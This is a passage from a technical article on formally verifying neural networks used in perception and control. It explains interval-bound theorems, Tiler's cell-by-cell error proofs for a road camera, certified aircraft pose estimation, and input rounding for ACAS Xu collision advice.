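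Each cell takes 2d + 1 sigmoids in d dimensions, or 5 in the room and 13 in six dimensions. With ReLUs, each cell takes 4d + 2, or 10 in the room, while the 2019 construction takes 10d − 3, or 17.

A classifier with one indicator per cell covers the whole room with 500 sigmoids. Interval bounds prove its label for every box of positions that lies within one cell and at least h = 0.1 m from the cell's borders. If the measured position can be off by r = 0.1 m, the proof covers the states at least 0.2 m from a border, which make up 36% of a cell. No network can exceed 64%. Reducing h to 0.01 m raises the share to 61% with the same 500 sigmoids and weights ten times as large. So for a classifier whose input is the state itself, there is a small network that interval bounds can certify.

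### From indicators to any continuous function

A steering angle or another general function needs more than one indicator per grid cell, because an input box may span many cells. Suppose f is 1 everywhere along a 10 m line, and a network adds up ten indicators, one for each metre. For a box that covers the whole line, each indicator has the bounds [0, 1], so the sum has the bounds [0, 10]. Baader and colleagues avoid this by cutting up the range of f as well as its domain. In the later version of the proof, the construction has four steps:

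1. Cut the range of f into slices of height η/3. (With ReLUs, η/2 is small enough.)
2. For each slice, list every box on the grid, large or small, throughout which f lies above the slice.
3. Add the indicators of all the listed boxes and pass the sum through another step, so that the result stays between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply each slice's result by the height of the slice and add up the slices.

If f is far enough above a slice throughout the input box, some listed box contains the whole input box. Its indicator is close to 1, and the step keeps the total close to 1 even if the bounds on the other indicators are loose. If f is far enough below the slice throughout the input box, all the indicators are close to 0. Only the few slices near the lowest and highest values of f on the input box can have loose bounds, and each adds at most its own height to the error.

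Rounding the input box outwards to the grid moves each side by up to the grid spacing h, so h must be small enough that f changes by less than one slice over that distance. On a closed and bounded region, the continuity of f guarantees that a single h works everywhere (the Heine–Cantor theorem). If f has Lipschitz constant L, an h just below η/(3L) is small enough.

For the steering angle that changes by at most 20 degrees per metre, a tolerance of 3 degrees gives slices of 1 degree and a spacing of about 0.05 m. Each axis of the room then has 201 grid lines. A box is bounded by two lines on each axis, so there are 20,100 choices per axis and about 404 million boxes on the floor. With 60 slices between −30 and 30 degrees, the network could need 24 billion indicators. Many are redundant, since a box inside a larger listed box adds nothing. Even so, a table with one angle per cell reaches the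 same precision with only 1,156 squares. The network's additional boxes keep the interval bounds tight on input boxes of every size.

For images, the number of boxes is impractically large. If the brightness of each of 1,024 pixels is divided into two intervals, the grid has 3^1024 boxes, or about 10^488. Wang and colleagues describe both constructions as exponential in the size of the domain, but networks much smaller than the ones these constructions produce may have equally tight bounds.

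The boxes in these proofs are hidden units of the network. The network outputs a number close to the value of f, not the label of a cell, so extending the proofs to a classifier requires one more argument.

### From a function to provable labels

Wang and colleagues start from an ideal classifier with two labels, one for outputs above 0.5 and one for outputs below. Suppose that within distance r of each input in a finite test set, the classifier's output stays strictly on one side of 0.5. The output then has a smallest distance g from 0.5 over all these neighbourhoods. A network with a tolerance below g gives every test input the same label as the ideal classifier, and interval bounds prove each label throughout its neighbourhood.

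For more than two labels, they keep the winning score and set all the others to zero, because separate intervals for two scores do not show which score is larger when the intervals overlap. They also assume that scores never tie, which cannot hold throughout a room with several cells because continuous scores must tie somewhere between one cell and the next. Replacing each score with its lead over the highest other score, or with zero if it has no lead, removes the problem. These leads are continuous, so the theorem applies to them, and ties are harmless as long as they occur outside the neighbourhoods to be certified.

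### Finding such a network

Neither theorem comes with a training method. Baader and colleagues say that they only show existence, and they leave open how large the network has to be and how hard it would be to find by standard training. They conclude that a trained network, being a continuous function, has a counterpart that is about as accurate and that interval bounds can certify about as well as a complete verifier can certify the original. If training does not find the counterpart, they reason, either the network was too small or the optimizer failed.

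Wang and colleagues showed that converting one network into the other is hard in general. They consider the task of finding, to within a tolerance η, the lowest and highest output of a network whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. This task is both NP-hard and coNP-hard for any η below 0.5. For larger η, or η equal to 0.5, it is trivial, because one can answer 0.5 for both.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network with one input per variable. With η = 0.25, the network's highest output is above 0.75 if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and at most 0.25 otherwise. Knowing the maximum to within 0.25 is therefore enough to tell whether the formula is satisfiable. A network with tight interval bounds would give the maximum in about two runs, so a fast way to build such a network from any given one would solve every problem in NP quickly.

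This result concerns the worst case as the number of inputs grows, so it is no obstacle for a classifier with two inputs, such as the 500 sigmoids above. For a camera with 1,024 pixels, it rules out a general conversion procedure unless P = NP, but it leaves open whether training can succeed on pictures of one room.

### Three points that intervals cannot handle

Two of the three people behind the first existence theorem later helped prove a result that seems to contradict it, and the third joined them. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. A network has a single output, which should be negative around the outer points and positive around the middle one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so each label could in principle hold at every distance below 1. They proved that no ReLU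 network lets interval bounds confirm all three labels for every radius below 1:

1. If the labels are right at every radius below 1, the output changes sign at −1 and at 1. It is continuous, so it equals 0 at both.
2. Whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs on a line, some interval strictly between them has interval bounds that contain this output.
3. Some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) therefore has bounds that contain 0. At any radius below 1 that is large enough to cover this interval, the proof for the middle point fails.

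The second step is the main theorem, whose proof goes through the operations of a network one by one. In the published version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) call the result a paradox, because every dataset has a network that classifies it robustly, but for some simple datasets intervals cannot prove this of any network.

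### Why both results are true

For example, a small network for the three points can output a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between −1.1 and −0.9, minus a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between 0.9 and 1.1, minus 0.5. Each ramp can be built from two ReLUs in sequence, so that its interval bounds are always exact.

At radius 0.9, the first ramp is 1 and the second is 0 throughout the middle interval, so the bounds there are [0.5, 0.5]. Around the outer points they are [−0.5, −0.5], so interval bounds prove all three labels. At radius 0.95, the first ramp can be as low as 0.75 in the middle interval and the second as high as 0.25, so the lower bound is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0 and the proof fails. The output is still at least 0.25 throughout this interval, because the two ramps reach those values at opposite ends.

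With ramps of width h, the proof works at every radius below 1 − h/4. Reducing h from 0.2 to 0.02 makes the ramps ten times steeper and raises this limit from 0.95 to 0.995 without adding a neuron. Interval bounds can certify some network at each radius below 1, but no single network at all of them. The existence theorems leave a gap between the classes and allow an error of η, whereas the impossibility theorem allows no gap, so no positive η is small enough for every radius.

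This matters little to an engineer, because a state within r of a grid line may have no stable label anyway, and the additional strip where interval bounds fail to certify the label can be made as thin as desired by using steep enough steps.

Mirman and colleagues believe their results help explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60% while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The three-point theorem alone is a weak explanation, because benchmarks fix the radius in advance, and at a fixed radius the existence theorem guarantees a certifiable network whenever a robust classifier with some gap exists. The size of that network and the difficulty of training it are more plausible causes.

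Their other theorem is more relevant to network design because it holds at a fixed radius. Suppose the room's ten columns are alternately black and white, and a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs outputs exactly 1 at the centre of each black column and −1 at the centre of each white one. Interval bounds cannot prove all ten colours at a radius of 0.2 m, even though one hidden layer is enough to give the right colour at every distance below half a metre from a centre. In general, if the centres are 2 apart and the radius α is at most 1, interval bounds cannot prove every colour once there are 2/α + 5 points, with 2/α rounded up. The existence theorem implies that deeper networks can avoid this failure.

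### Tighter bounds

Methods more precise than intervals also bound the range of each neuron, but they keep some of its relation to the inputs. *DeepPoly* bounds each ReLU with one straight line above and one below. The *triangle relaxation* uses one line above and two below, which form the tightest convex shape around a single ReLU. *Multi-neuron relaxations* enclose several ReLUs together.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions can be represented by a ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every box, in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. The table gives their answers for piecewise-linear functions of one input, including earlier results for interval bounds.

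| Method | Never changes direction | Convex | Any shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first column of answers suggests a way around the three-point theorem for cells along a line. The network can have nine outputs, x − 1 to x − 9, instead of one that rises and falls again. The number of positive outputs gives the column. Each output only rises as x increases, so its interval bounds are exact and prove the column for every interval strictly between two grid lines. Another nine outputs give the row in the same way. This depends on the network receiving the coordinates directly. If the input is a camera image, "right of the 3 m line" may be a function of the pixels that rises and falls many times.

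With two or more inputs, even the triangle relaxation is not exact for simple functions such as the maximum of x and y. The usual network for this function is y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible output is 1, but intervals give an upper bound of 2 and the triangle relaxation gives 1.5. The 2023 paper proves that no other finite ReLU network for this function makes the triangle bounds exact on every box. However, the existence theorems carry over to the tighter methods, so for any positive tolerance there is still a network whose bounds are exact to within that tolerance.

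For convex functions of one input, the triangle relaxation is exact on exponentially more networks than DeepPoly is. Baader and colleagues therefore suspect that training with tighter bounds could produce better networks if someone overcame the optimization difficulties that have so far favoured plain intervals.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that multi-neuron relaxations are also inexact for some ReLU networks, so the barrier applies to all convex relaxations. They found two ways to make the bounds exact. One is to add a polynomial number of specially designed ReLUs to the network, which does not work for methods that treat each neuron separately. The other is to divide the input region into convex pieces and bound the network on each piece. Single-neuron methods can do this too, but the number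 of pieces they need scales worse.

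## How to prove an error bound for every image a camera can produce

A proof for the whole state space requires a finite list of boxes that together contain every picture the camera can take, along with the right answer for each box. These pictures are hard to list directly, so Yang and Rinard's algorithm, *Tiler*, divides the states into groups and uses a model of the camera to convert each group into a box of pictures.

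### The five steps of Tiler

For a network that outputs a number, Tiler works as follows:

1. Divide the state space into cells that leave no gaps.
2. For each cell, find an interval [l, u] that contains the right answer for every state in the cell.
3. Use the camera model to find the lowest and highest value each pixel can take while the state stays in the cell. These ranges define a box that contains every picture from the cell.
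4. Compute an interval [l′, u′] that contains the network's output for every picture in the box.
5. Compare the two intervals. For states in this cell, the error is at most max(u′ − l, u − l′).

Yang and Rinard call the box an infinity-norm ball, although its width varies from pixel to pixel. If sensor noise can change each pixel by up to r, widening each pixel's range by r on both sides makes the box cover the noisy images too.

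Any state that can produce a feasible picture lies in some cell, because the cells leave no gaps. The right answer then lies in that cell's [l, u], the picture lies in its box, and the network's output lies in [l′, u′]. The formula gives the largest possible distance between a number in [l, u] and a number in [l′, u′], so the network's error on the picture can't exceed it. The largest bound over all cells therefore holds for every feasible picture.

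If two states can produce the same picture, that picture has two right answers, and the argument applies to both. For example, if the floor of the room looked identical from two positions 4 m apart, the bound for at least one of their cells would be 2 m or more for any network.

### One cell worked by hand

The main case study estimates the position of a camera on a simulated road. The state is the camera's sideways offset δ from the centre line and its viewing angle θ. One unit of length is roughly 5 cm. The camera is 20 units above the road, the centre line is 4 units wide, and a side line runs 50 units away on either side. The picture has 32 by 32 greyscale pixels, with brightness 0 for the sky, 0.3 for the road, 0.7 for the centre line and 1 for the side lines. At the edge of a line, the brightness changes gradually over 2 units.

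A ray from each pixel in the lower half of the picture meets the road at some sideways position x. The camera equations that Yang and Rinard give reduce to

x = δ + 20 × (p cos θ − sin θ) / q

Here p is the pixel's distance to the right of the picture's centre and q is its distance below the centre, both measured in focal lengths. As an example, we can take the cell with offsets from 2.0 to 2.1 and angles from 0° to 0.1°, and the pixel with p = −0.08 and q = 2.

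1. The smallest x is 1.18, at an offset of 2.0 and an angle of 0.1°. The largest is 1.30, at an offset of 2.1 and an angle of 0°.
2. At the right-hand edge of the centre line, the brightness falls from 0.7 at x = 1 to 0.3 at x = 3. This pixel's brightness therefore lies between 0.640 and 0.663.
3. The same calculation for every other pixel completes the box. The 512 pixels in the upper half always show the sky, so their range is the single value 0. Pixels that see only bare road stay at 0.3.
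4. Suppose a solver finds that the network's offset output lies between 1.7 and 2.5 on the whole box.
5. The error bound for the cell is max(2.5 − 2.0, 2.1 − 1.7) = 0.5 units, or about 2.5 cm.

### Exact output ranges

Interval bounds would be valid in step 4, but Yang and Rinard use a slower method that finds the exact output range. It expresses the network as a *mixed-integer linear program*, which maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Weighted sums are already linear. If a ReLU has input z between a and b and output y, the program describes it with a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

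y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ b × s, y ≤ z − a × (1 − s)

The second and fourth conditions force y to equal z when s = 1, and the first and third force y to be 0 when s = 0. These are the two cases of a ReLU, so the program represents it exactly.

For the small two-score network on which interval bounds failed, a mixed-integer program can minimise the difference between the scores directly, giving an exact minimum of 0.5.

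The amount of computation depends on the number of switches. If quick bounds show that z cannot change sign within the box, the ReLU needs no switch. The method therefore starts with quick bounds on every neuron and computes tighter ones only where needed. For each road cell, Yang and Rinard solve four problems to find the minimum and maximum of the offset and angle outputs. They reuse the preliminary bounds for all four.

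### Results for the road camera

In the road study, Yang and Rinard verify a regression network with two convolutional layers, a layer of 100 neurons and two outputs. They trained it on 130,000 simulated pictures, with offsets and angles drawn from a slightly wider range than the proof covers.

The proof covers offsets from −40 to 40 units and angles from −60° to 60°. Dividing this range into cells of 0.1 units by 0.1° gives 960,000 cells and 3.84 million optimisation problems. Solving them took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or roughly half a second of processor time per problem.

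| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Proved bound for the whole state space | 12.66 units | 7.13° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units | 4.08° |
| Proved bound for 99% of the state space | 2.65 units | 3.69° |

The sampled errors come from a grid of states 0.05 apart, so they are only lower limits on the worst error, and a larger one may lie between the samples. The network's true worst offset error is therefore between 9.12 and 12.66 units, or about 46 to 63 cm. Most of the large bound reflects a real weakness of the network. Unlike a single accuracy figure, a map of the bounds over the state space shows where that weakness is. Outside the worst 1% of the state space, the offset error is at most about 13 cm.

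### Why the bounds are too large

Part of the excess comes from comparing whole intervals. For the cell with offsets from 2.0 to 2.1, a perfect network's outputs also range from 2.0 to 2.1, so the formula gives an error bound of 0.1 instead of zero. This effect adds at most the width of the cell to the bound.

The rest comes from pictures in the box that the camera cannot take. As the camera moves right, a pixel on one edge of the centre line gets brighter while a pixel on the other edge gets darker. The box gives each pixel its own range, so it also contains pictures in which both get brighter, as if the line had become wider. The solver has to account for the network's output on these impossible pictures.

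In 99% of the state space, the offset bound exceeds the sampled error by less than 1.41 units. Because the cells are 0.1 units wide, comparing intervals adds at most 0.1 units to this gap. Where the gap is much larger than 0.1 units, it must come mainly from images the camera cannot produce or from errors the sampling missed.

A proof can exclude some impossible images by including how the pixels depend on the state. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) does this for a robot whose network computes steering commands from the readings of a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The method divides the robot's workspace into sets, and within each set the readings are a linear function of the robot's position plus a constant. A solver can then vary the position, which determines the readings, so the readings cannot vary independently.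 The division into sets is only part of the proof.

### The cheapest cell size

Yang and Rinard repeated the road proof with cells of width 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Smaller cells always gave tighter bounds because they reduce both causes of excess. Total solving time, however, was lowest at a width of about 0.2.

Below a cell width of 0.2, the total time depends mainly on the number of cells. Reducing the width from 0.2 to 0.05 raises that number from 240,000 to 3.84 million. Above 0.2, the individual problems become much harder, because larger boxes let many more ReLUs change sign and each of these needs a switch. Increasing the width from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves only a quarter as many cells, yet the total time rises, so the average time per cell must grow more than fourfold.

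A later version of the paper adds adaptive division. It starts with cells 0.2 wide and splits a cell into four if its bound is too large or a problem takes longer than five seconds. It stops at a width of 0.05. With permitted errors of 2.65 units and 3.69°, this verified 99.7% of the state space in 9.05 hours. An even grid of the smallest cells took 45.5 hours to verify the same share. Over 80% of the state space needed no splitting.

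### Proving labels instead of numbers

For a classifier, step 2 finds every label that is correct somewhere in the cell. Tiler cannot verify a cell with more than one such label, so cells should not cross a border between labels. The original version of step 4 computes a separate range for each label's score and requires the correct label's lowest possible score to be above the highest possible score of any other label. The later version uses a stronger test, which computes a lower bound on the difference between the correct label's score and each other label's score.

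For the room, an engineer might keep the 100 labels for squares 1 m wide and divide the floor into 40,000 proof cells 0.05 m wide. Each proof cell has one right label and 99 wrong ones, which makes 3.96 million problems, about as many as in the road study. With separate output heads for columns and rows, each cell has only 9 + 9 wrong labels, which makes 720,000 problems in total.

Even a perfect network cannot pass this test everywhere. The boxes on either side of a grid line both contain the pictures taken exactly on the line, so at least one of the two adjacent proof cells must fail all along every grid line. At most about 91% of the floor can therefore pass.

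The lists of acceptable labels described earlier solve this problem. If the engineer accepts either label in the proof cells next to a grid line, the solver compares every other label with the higher-scoring of the two. The mixed-integer encoding allows this because it can represent the maximum of several numbers. An accepted label may then belong to the neighbouring square, whose centre is up to 0.55 m away in the relevant coordinate. If every proof cell passes, the position error is at most 0.55 m everywhere in the room. If cells farther from the line also fail, the engineer can widen the strip in which both labels are accepted, and the bound grows by the same amount.

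Yang and Rinard tested the classification version on a network that uses 1,024 simulated LiDAR distances to classify a sign as a square, a triangle or a circle. The sensor can be 30 to 60 units from the sign and up to 45° to either side. The labels are shapes, so this study does not classify cells of a continuous quantity either. They also tested a *binarized* network, whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden values are 0 or 1. For such a network, the proof becomes a purely logical problem that a specialised solver can solve quickly.

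| Network | Cells per shape | Time | State space verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,400 | 17,124 s | 96.9% |
| Ordinary | 21,600 | 35,599 s | 98.6% |
| Ordinary | Adaptive | 7,563 s | 98.6% |
| Binarized | 5,400 | 34.9 s | 96.3% |
| Binarized | 21,600 | 180.9 s | 98.3% |
| Binarized | Adaptive | 34.8 s | 98.3% |

The proof for the ordinary network succeeded everywhere for triangles. In some cells where the proof failed, the solver found a misclassified input that did not look like the true shape, which suggests the box was too large. In others, the network misclassified an input that looked normal, which is probably a real weakness in the network.

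The LiDAR noise follows a bell curve and has no upper limit, so no finite box can contain every reading. Yang and Rinard extend each range by five standard deviations on both sides, which keeps all 1,024 readings inside the box with a probability above 99.9%. The guarantee therefore holds for each scan with that probability. At ten scans a second, a reading could fall outside its range as often as once every three minutes, although the network may still give the right label.

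### Checking whether a new picture is covered

The proof doesn't cover pictures outside the boxes, so the system should check whether each new picture lies in a box while it operates. Tiler stores all the boxes, and a picture lies in a box if every pixel is within its range. Searching all the boxes in the road study took 1.04 seconds per picture.

The network's output makes the search faster. If a picture lies in a cell's box, the network's output is within the cell's error bound of every right answer in that cell. The search can therefore skip every cell whose right answers differ from the output by more than the global bound, without missing any box that contains the picture. In the road study, a window of 12.66 units and 7.13° on each side of the output contains about 36,000 of the 960,000 cells, or one in 26. The measured search time also fell by a factor of 26, to 0.04 seconds.

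The modelled camera cannot take a picture that lies outside every box. Some pictures inside the boxes are also impossible, and Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide exactly whether a picture is feasible. If a picture is in a box, the proof guarantees that the same box contains a feasible picture for which the network's error is within the bound, and that the network's outputs for the two pictures are close.

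The test also does not check whether the scene is real. Suppose the camera is at an offset of 30 units, but someone has put up a screen showing the road as seen from an offset of 2. The picture lies in a box, the network outputs about 2, and every check passes even though the error is about 28 units.

Yang and Rinard tried the search on 500 normal pictures, 500 with random noise on every pixel, and 500 from a different road with a double centre line. It accepted all the normal pictures and rejected all the others. The boxes contain every feasible picture by construction, so the search was certain to accept the normal ones. The noisy pictures were easy to reject because the boxes allow only one value for each of the 512 sky pixels. The different road was a more informative test, but it was only one scene.

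### Finding the position without trusting a network

The boxes also limit the position directly. If a picture is feasible, the true state must lie in one of the cells whose boxes contain the picture. When these cells are all close together, they can give a tighter error bound than the network's worst case, and this bound doesn't depend on the network. Two methods for aircraft build on this idea. Both return a cell or a group of cells, so they are closer to cell classification than Tiler is, but they select the cells by geometric tests instead of training a network to predict them.

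Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, estimate an aircraft's position relative to a runway. The state has four coordinates, three for position and one for pitch. An *event camera*, which responds to changes in brightness and detects edges well, supplies black-and-white pictures. The method works as follows:

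1. Write the camera geometry as a neural network with weights chosen by hand, so that tools for network verification can handle it.
2. Divide the state space into infinity-norm balls, and compute which pixels the runway's border lines could light up from each ball.
3. For a new picture, erase all pixels that the runway could not light up from a given ball. Then check whether the remaining lines have an angle and position that are possible from that ball.
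4. Pass the cleaned picture to an ordinary trained network. If its estimate lies in the set of states that passed the checks, use it. Otherwise, use the centre of the set.

If the set is a single ball of radius ρ, the centre is at most ρ from the truth. An estimate that the method keeps can be up to 2ρ from the truth, because the two may be on opposite sides of the ball. Always using the centre would halve the worst-case error, but a good network is probably more accurate on average.

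The guarantee assumes a runway of known dimensions and an ideal *pinhole camera*, in which light travels in straight lines through a single point. Other objects must not touch the pixels around the runway lines or look like a runway. Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the method on data from event cameras.

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) extends the approach to all six coordinates of position and orientation and removes the trained network. The method needs one black-and-white picture of a target with a known shape, such as a runway marking. Before the flight, it divides the possible poses into boxes and computes every pixel that the target could light up from each box. When a picture arrives, it discards any box from which the target could not have lit all of the lit pixels. It then uses a record of how the target's corners move with the pose to shrink the remaining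 boxes, ruling out poses that would put a corner outside the lit pixels.

They simulated 100 random poses during a landing, using three different runway markings as targets. The true pose was always in the certified set. The last two columns give the average share of the six-dimensional pose space that remained possible.

| Target | Boxes | Preparation | Time per picture | Left after discarding boxes | Left after shrinking |
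|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 30 | 5,979 | 1.86 h | 2.81 s | 1.29% | 0.16% |
| Letter R | 3,966 | 0.53 h | 2.10 s | 4.28% | 0.30% |
| Stripes | 1,405 | 0.17 h | 2.10 s | 4.82% | 0.64% |

Shrinking the boxes makes a coarse division workable. An even grid with 5,979 boxes would have only about four per axis. The percentages make the estimates look more precise than they are, because in six dimensions a box with 0.16% of the volume still spans about a third of each coordinate's range if it has the same proportions as the whole space. The certified sets were much smaller close to the runway than far away, where many different poses give nearly the same picture. To compare this method with a required precision ε, an engineer would need the width of the certified set in each coordinate.

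Ladner and colleagues also tested 138 real pictures of a road sign, using a motion-capture system to measure the true pose. The certified set contained the true pose for every picture. On average, it covered 5.54% of the pose space for raw pictures and 1.17% after simple noise removal. If the pictures are a representative random sample, we can be 95% confident from these 138 successes that the method fails on fewer than about 2.1% of such pictures.

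The method assumes that the target is clearly visible, that noise changes at most a fixed number of pixels, and that noise never switches off a pixel on the target's edge. For the real pictures, Ladner and colleagues used measurements to set the noise limit at 1% of the pixels. The proof holds only for pictures within this limit, and a finite set of measurements cannot ensure that every future picture will be.

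They also argue that neural networks are too opaque for global guarantees of correctness. This is too strong as a general statement, since Tiler gives such a guarantee for the road network. It is more plausible as a practical warning about six-dimensional problems, where Tiler would need far too many cells.

### When the real camera differs from the model

All these proofs cover only images that a mathematical model produces. The road model has no shadows, rain, other cars or worn paint, and its camera never changes height. Even a small departure from the model can change a pixel by much more than the range computed for a cell. Suppose the camera is at an offset of 23 units, looks straight ahead, and rises by one unit, or 5 cm, when the car goes over a bump. In the row of pixels from the worked example, the rightmost pixel showed the edge of the side line and now shows the line's full white.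 Its brightness rises from 0.58 to 1, while the range for a cell 0.1 units wide spans only about 0.04.

Checking whether the picture lies in a box may detect the problem, but the system has no guarantee until the car settles. With the road study's boxes, pictures would constantly fall outside, because a real sky doesn't have a brightness of exactly zero in every pixel. The perfect scores on simulated pictures are therefore weak evidence of how often the guarantee would cover a real camera's pictures.

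An engineer can make the model more realistic by adding the camera's height as a third state coordinate, which multiplies the number of cells. Alternatively, the engineer can widen each pixel's range to cover every height that may occur. This keeps the number of cells the same but adds more impossible images to the boxes, so the error bounds grow. Either way, the engineer must assume limits on how much the height, light and lens can vary, and measurements can support those limits but not prove them. Statistical models of perception error don't need a camera model, but they give guarantees of a different kind.

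### Learning the camera model from pictures

When no formula describes the camera well enough, a second neural network can learn to generate its images. In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) train a network that takes a car's angle and its distance from a lane marker and generates the corresponding 16-by-16-pixel image. They feed this image into the network that estimates the distance. A solver then analyzes the combined network, whose only inputs are the distance and the angle.

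This arrangement avoids the boxes of impossible pictures because the solver considers only pictures that come from an actual distance and angle. When a proof fails, the solver can report the distance and angle at which the estimate is wrong, so an engineer can take a real picture from that position.

Serrano and colleagues divided a range of distances and angles into 400 cells, each about 13 cm by 0.6°, and allowed an error of 0.25 m. The solver proved 218 cells correct, found errors in 56 and could not decide the other 126. The analysis took 208 hours with up to five cells running at once, so solving took at most 2.6 hours per cell on average. Tiler took about two seconds of processor time per road cell, but its cells were much smaller and the two studies used different networks and solvers. As in the road study, the estimator outputs a number, and the cells are only part of the proof.

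A second experiment added breaks in the lane marker. The generator had an extra input for the width of the break, whose effect it learned from altered training pictures. With a permitted error of 0.5 m, the solver proved 89 of 242 cells correct and found errors in 88. These proofs cover only the kinds of break the generator learned to draw, within the part of the extra input's range the solver examined.

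Serrano and colleagues describe their guarantee as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", where the decoder is the image generator. In the first experiment, the generator's pictures had an average similarity of 0.823 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. A proved cell may therefore contain a real picture that the estimator gets wrong, and an error found in a generated picture may occur only because the picture is inaccurate. The two networks were also trained on the same 10,000 simulated pictures. If none of these showed a shadow across the lane marker, the estimator could not learn to handle shadows, and the generator cannot produce one to reveal the problem.

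*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) studies a network that Audi developed, for which it is also hard to write down which camera or LiDAR inputs a proof should cover. The method therefore uses machine learning to describe those inputs and applies exact verification to the layers near the output. The proof needs no formula for the camera, but it holds only for inputs that fit the learned description.

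## How to get a guarantee by rounding inputs and checking every cell

The proofs described so far have to bound a network's output over a whole set of inputs. Rounding the inputs avoids this. The system replaces every input in a cell with one representative, such as the cell's centre, and passes only the representative to the network. All inputs in the cell then produce the same output, so running the network once per cell is enough to check the whole state space.

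Suppose the robot has to leave the room through a door in the top wall, above the last of the ten columns. It knows its exact position and can move 1 m to the right or 1 m up. A tiny network computes the score 8.8 − x, where x is the robot's distance from the left wall. The robot moves right if the score is positive and up if it is negative. If it moves up from the top row in any column but the last, it hits the wall.

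With rounding, every position between 8 and 9 m becomes 8.5 m, where the score is 0.3, so the robot moves right. Every position between 9 and 10 m becomes 9.5 m, where the score is −0.7, so it moves up. The other eight columns have higher scores. Ten evaluations therefore prove that the robot never hits the wall.

Without rounding, a robot in the top row at 8.9 m gets a score of −0.1 and moves up into the wall, even though the network is right at the centre of every square. The proof covers the network with the rounding step in front of it, so the robot has to run both. If an engineer later removes the rounding, perhaps because it makes the movements jerky, the guarantee no longer holds.

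Running the network once for a cell shows the output for that cell, but not whether the output suits every state in it. Here it does, because a move of 1 m to the right from anywhere in one square ends in the next square. Measurement errors still matter, since a reading near a grid line can round to the wrong cell.

### Rounding for aircraft collision avoidance

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) applies this idea to ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. The system gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table. According to *Reluplex* (2017), which presents an early network verifier, the table takes more than 2 GB, and 45 small networks that take less than 3 MB can replace it. These networks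 became a standard test for verifiers because a network that approximates the table may still give dangerous advice for some inputs.

Jia and Rinard put a rounding layer q in front of the network f, so the system computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x). The layer rounds each coordinate to the nearest value in the table, which has 32 distances to the intruder, 41 values for each of two angles, and 4 values for each aircraft's speed. The network can therefore receive only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 different inputs. Two other quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network to use.

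Rounding leaves the table's own points unchanged, so it cannot affect the accuracy there. A small network chose the same advisory as the table at 96.87% of the points, and a larger one at 98.54%. Rounding does change inputs between the points. For example, the table's angles are 9 degrees apart, so an angle can shift by up to 4.5 degrees. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which advice from the nearest table entry was effective at avoiding collisions. However, *Reluplex* notes that a continuous network can sometimes outperform the table, and rounding to the table's grid gives up that advantage. A finer grid would recover some of it but require more checks.

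The table compares enumeration with ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal computation. The tested property requires a strong left turn when an intruder is nearby in a certain direction, even if the previous advisory was a weak right turn.

| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, one property | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Enumeration, one property | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
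| Enumeration, all 860,672 inputs | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal ran on several processor cores, while enumeration ran on one. ReluVal took 275 times as long on the larger network as on the small one, but full enumeration took only about twice as long. Once the outputs for all 860,672 inputs are known, an engineer can also check any number of other properties against them. ReluVal's guarantee is broader, however, because it covers the original network at every real-valued input. Jia and Rinard trained their own networks because the original training data were not public, so the times may differ for the original 45 networks.

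Unlike most verifiers, enumeration can also account for floating-point rounding, which can invalidate other certificates. The engineer only has to run the check with the software and hardware that will be used in flight. Every computer already rounds its inputs to a finite set, but five 32-bit numbers have about 10^48 combinations. The rounding layer reduces them to fewer than a million and adds only about 2% to the running time.

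Checking a single property can require checking grid points just outside its region, because inputs near the edge may round to them. The property above covers intruders at angles from −22.9 to −8.0 degrees. Jia and Rinard checked the 60 grid points inside the region, which include the angles −18 and −9 degrees. But a reading of −22.8 degrees rounds to −27, which is outside the region and so was not among the points they checked. Their formal definition avoids this gap because it requires checking every grid point that an input in the region rounds to, which would add at least 30 points here. Enumerating the whole grid also covers these points.

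Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, used rounding only in their analysis. They rounded the states so that they could analyze the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. When the analysis failed to prove safety, they made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also occur in the original system without rounding. These collisions are conclusive because anyone can reproduce them there. A proof of safety for the rounded version would not have carried over to the original so easily.

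### A table with three exceptions

Enumeration finds every mistake on the grid, so the engineer can correct each one by storing the right answer. Even if the network is inaccurate, it and the stored answers together reproduce a table exactly.

Suppose someone builds short walls along the right-hand side of three squares in the room, none of them in the top row or the last column. The engineer proceeds as follows:

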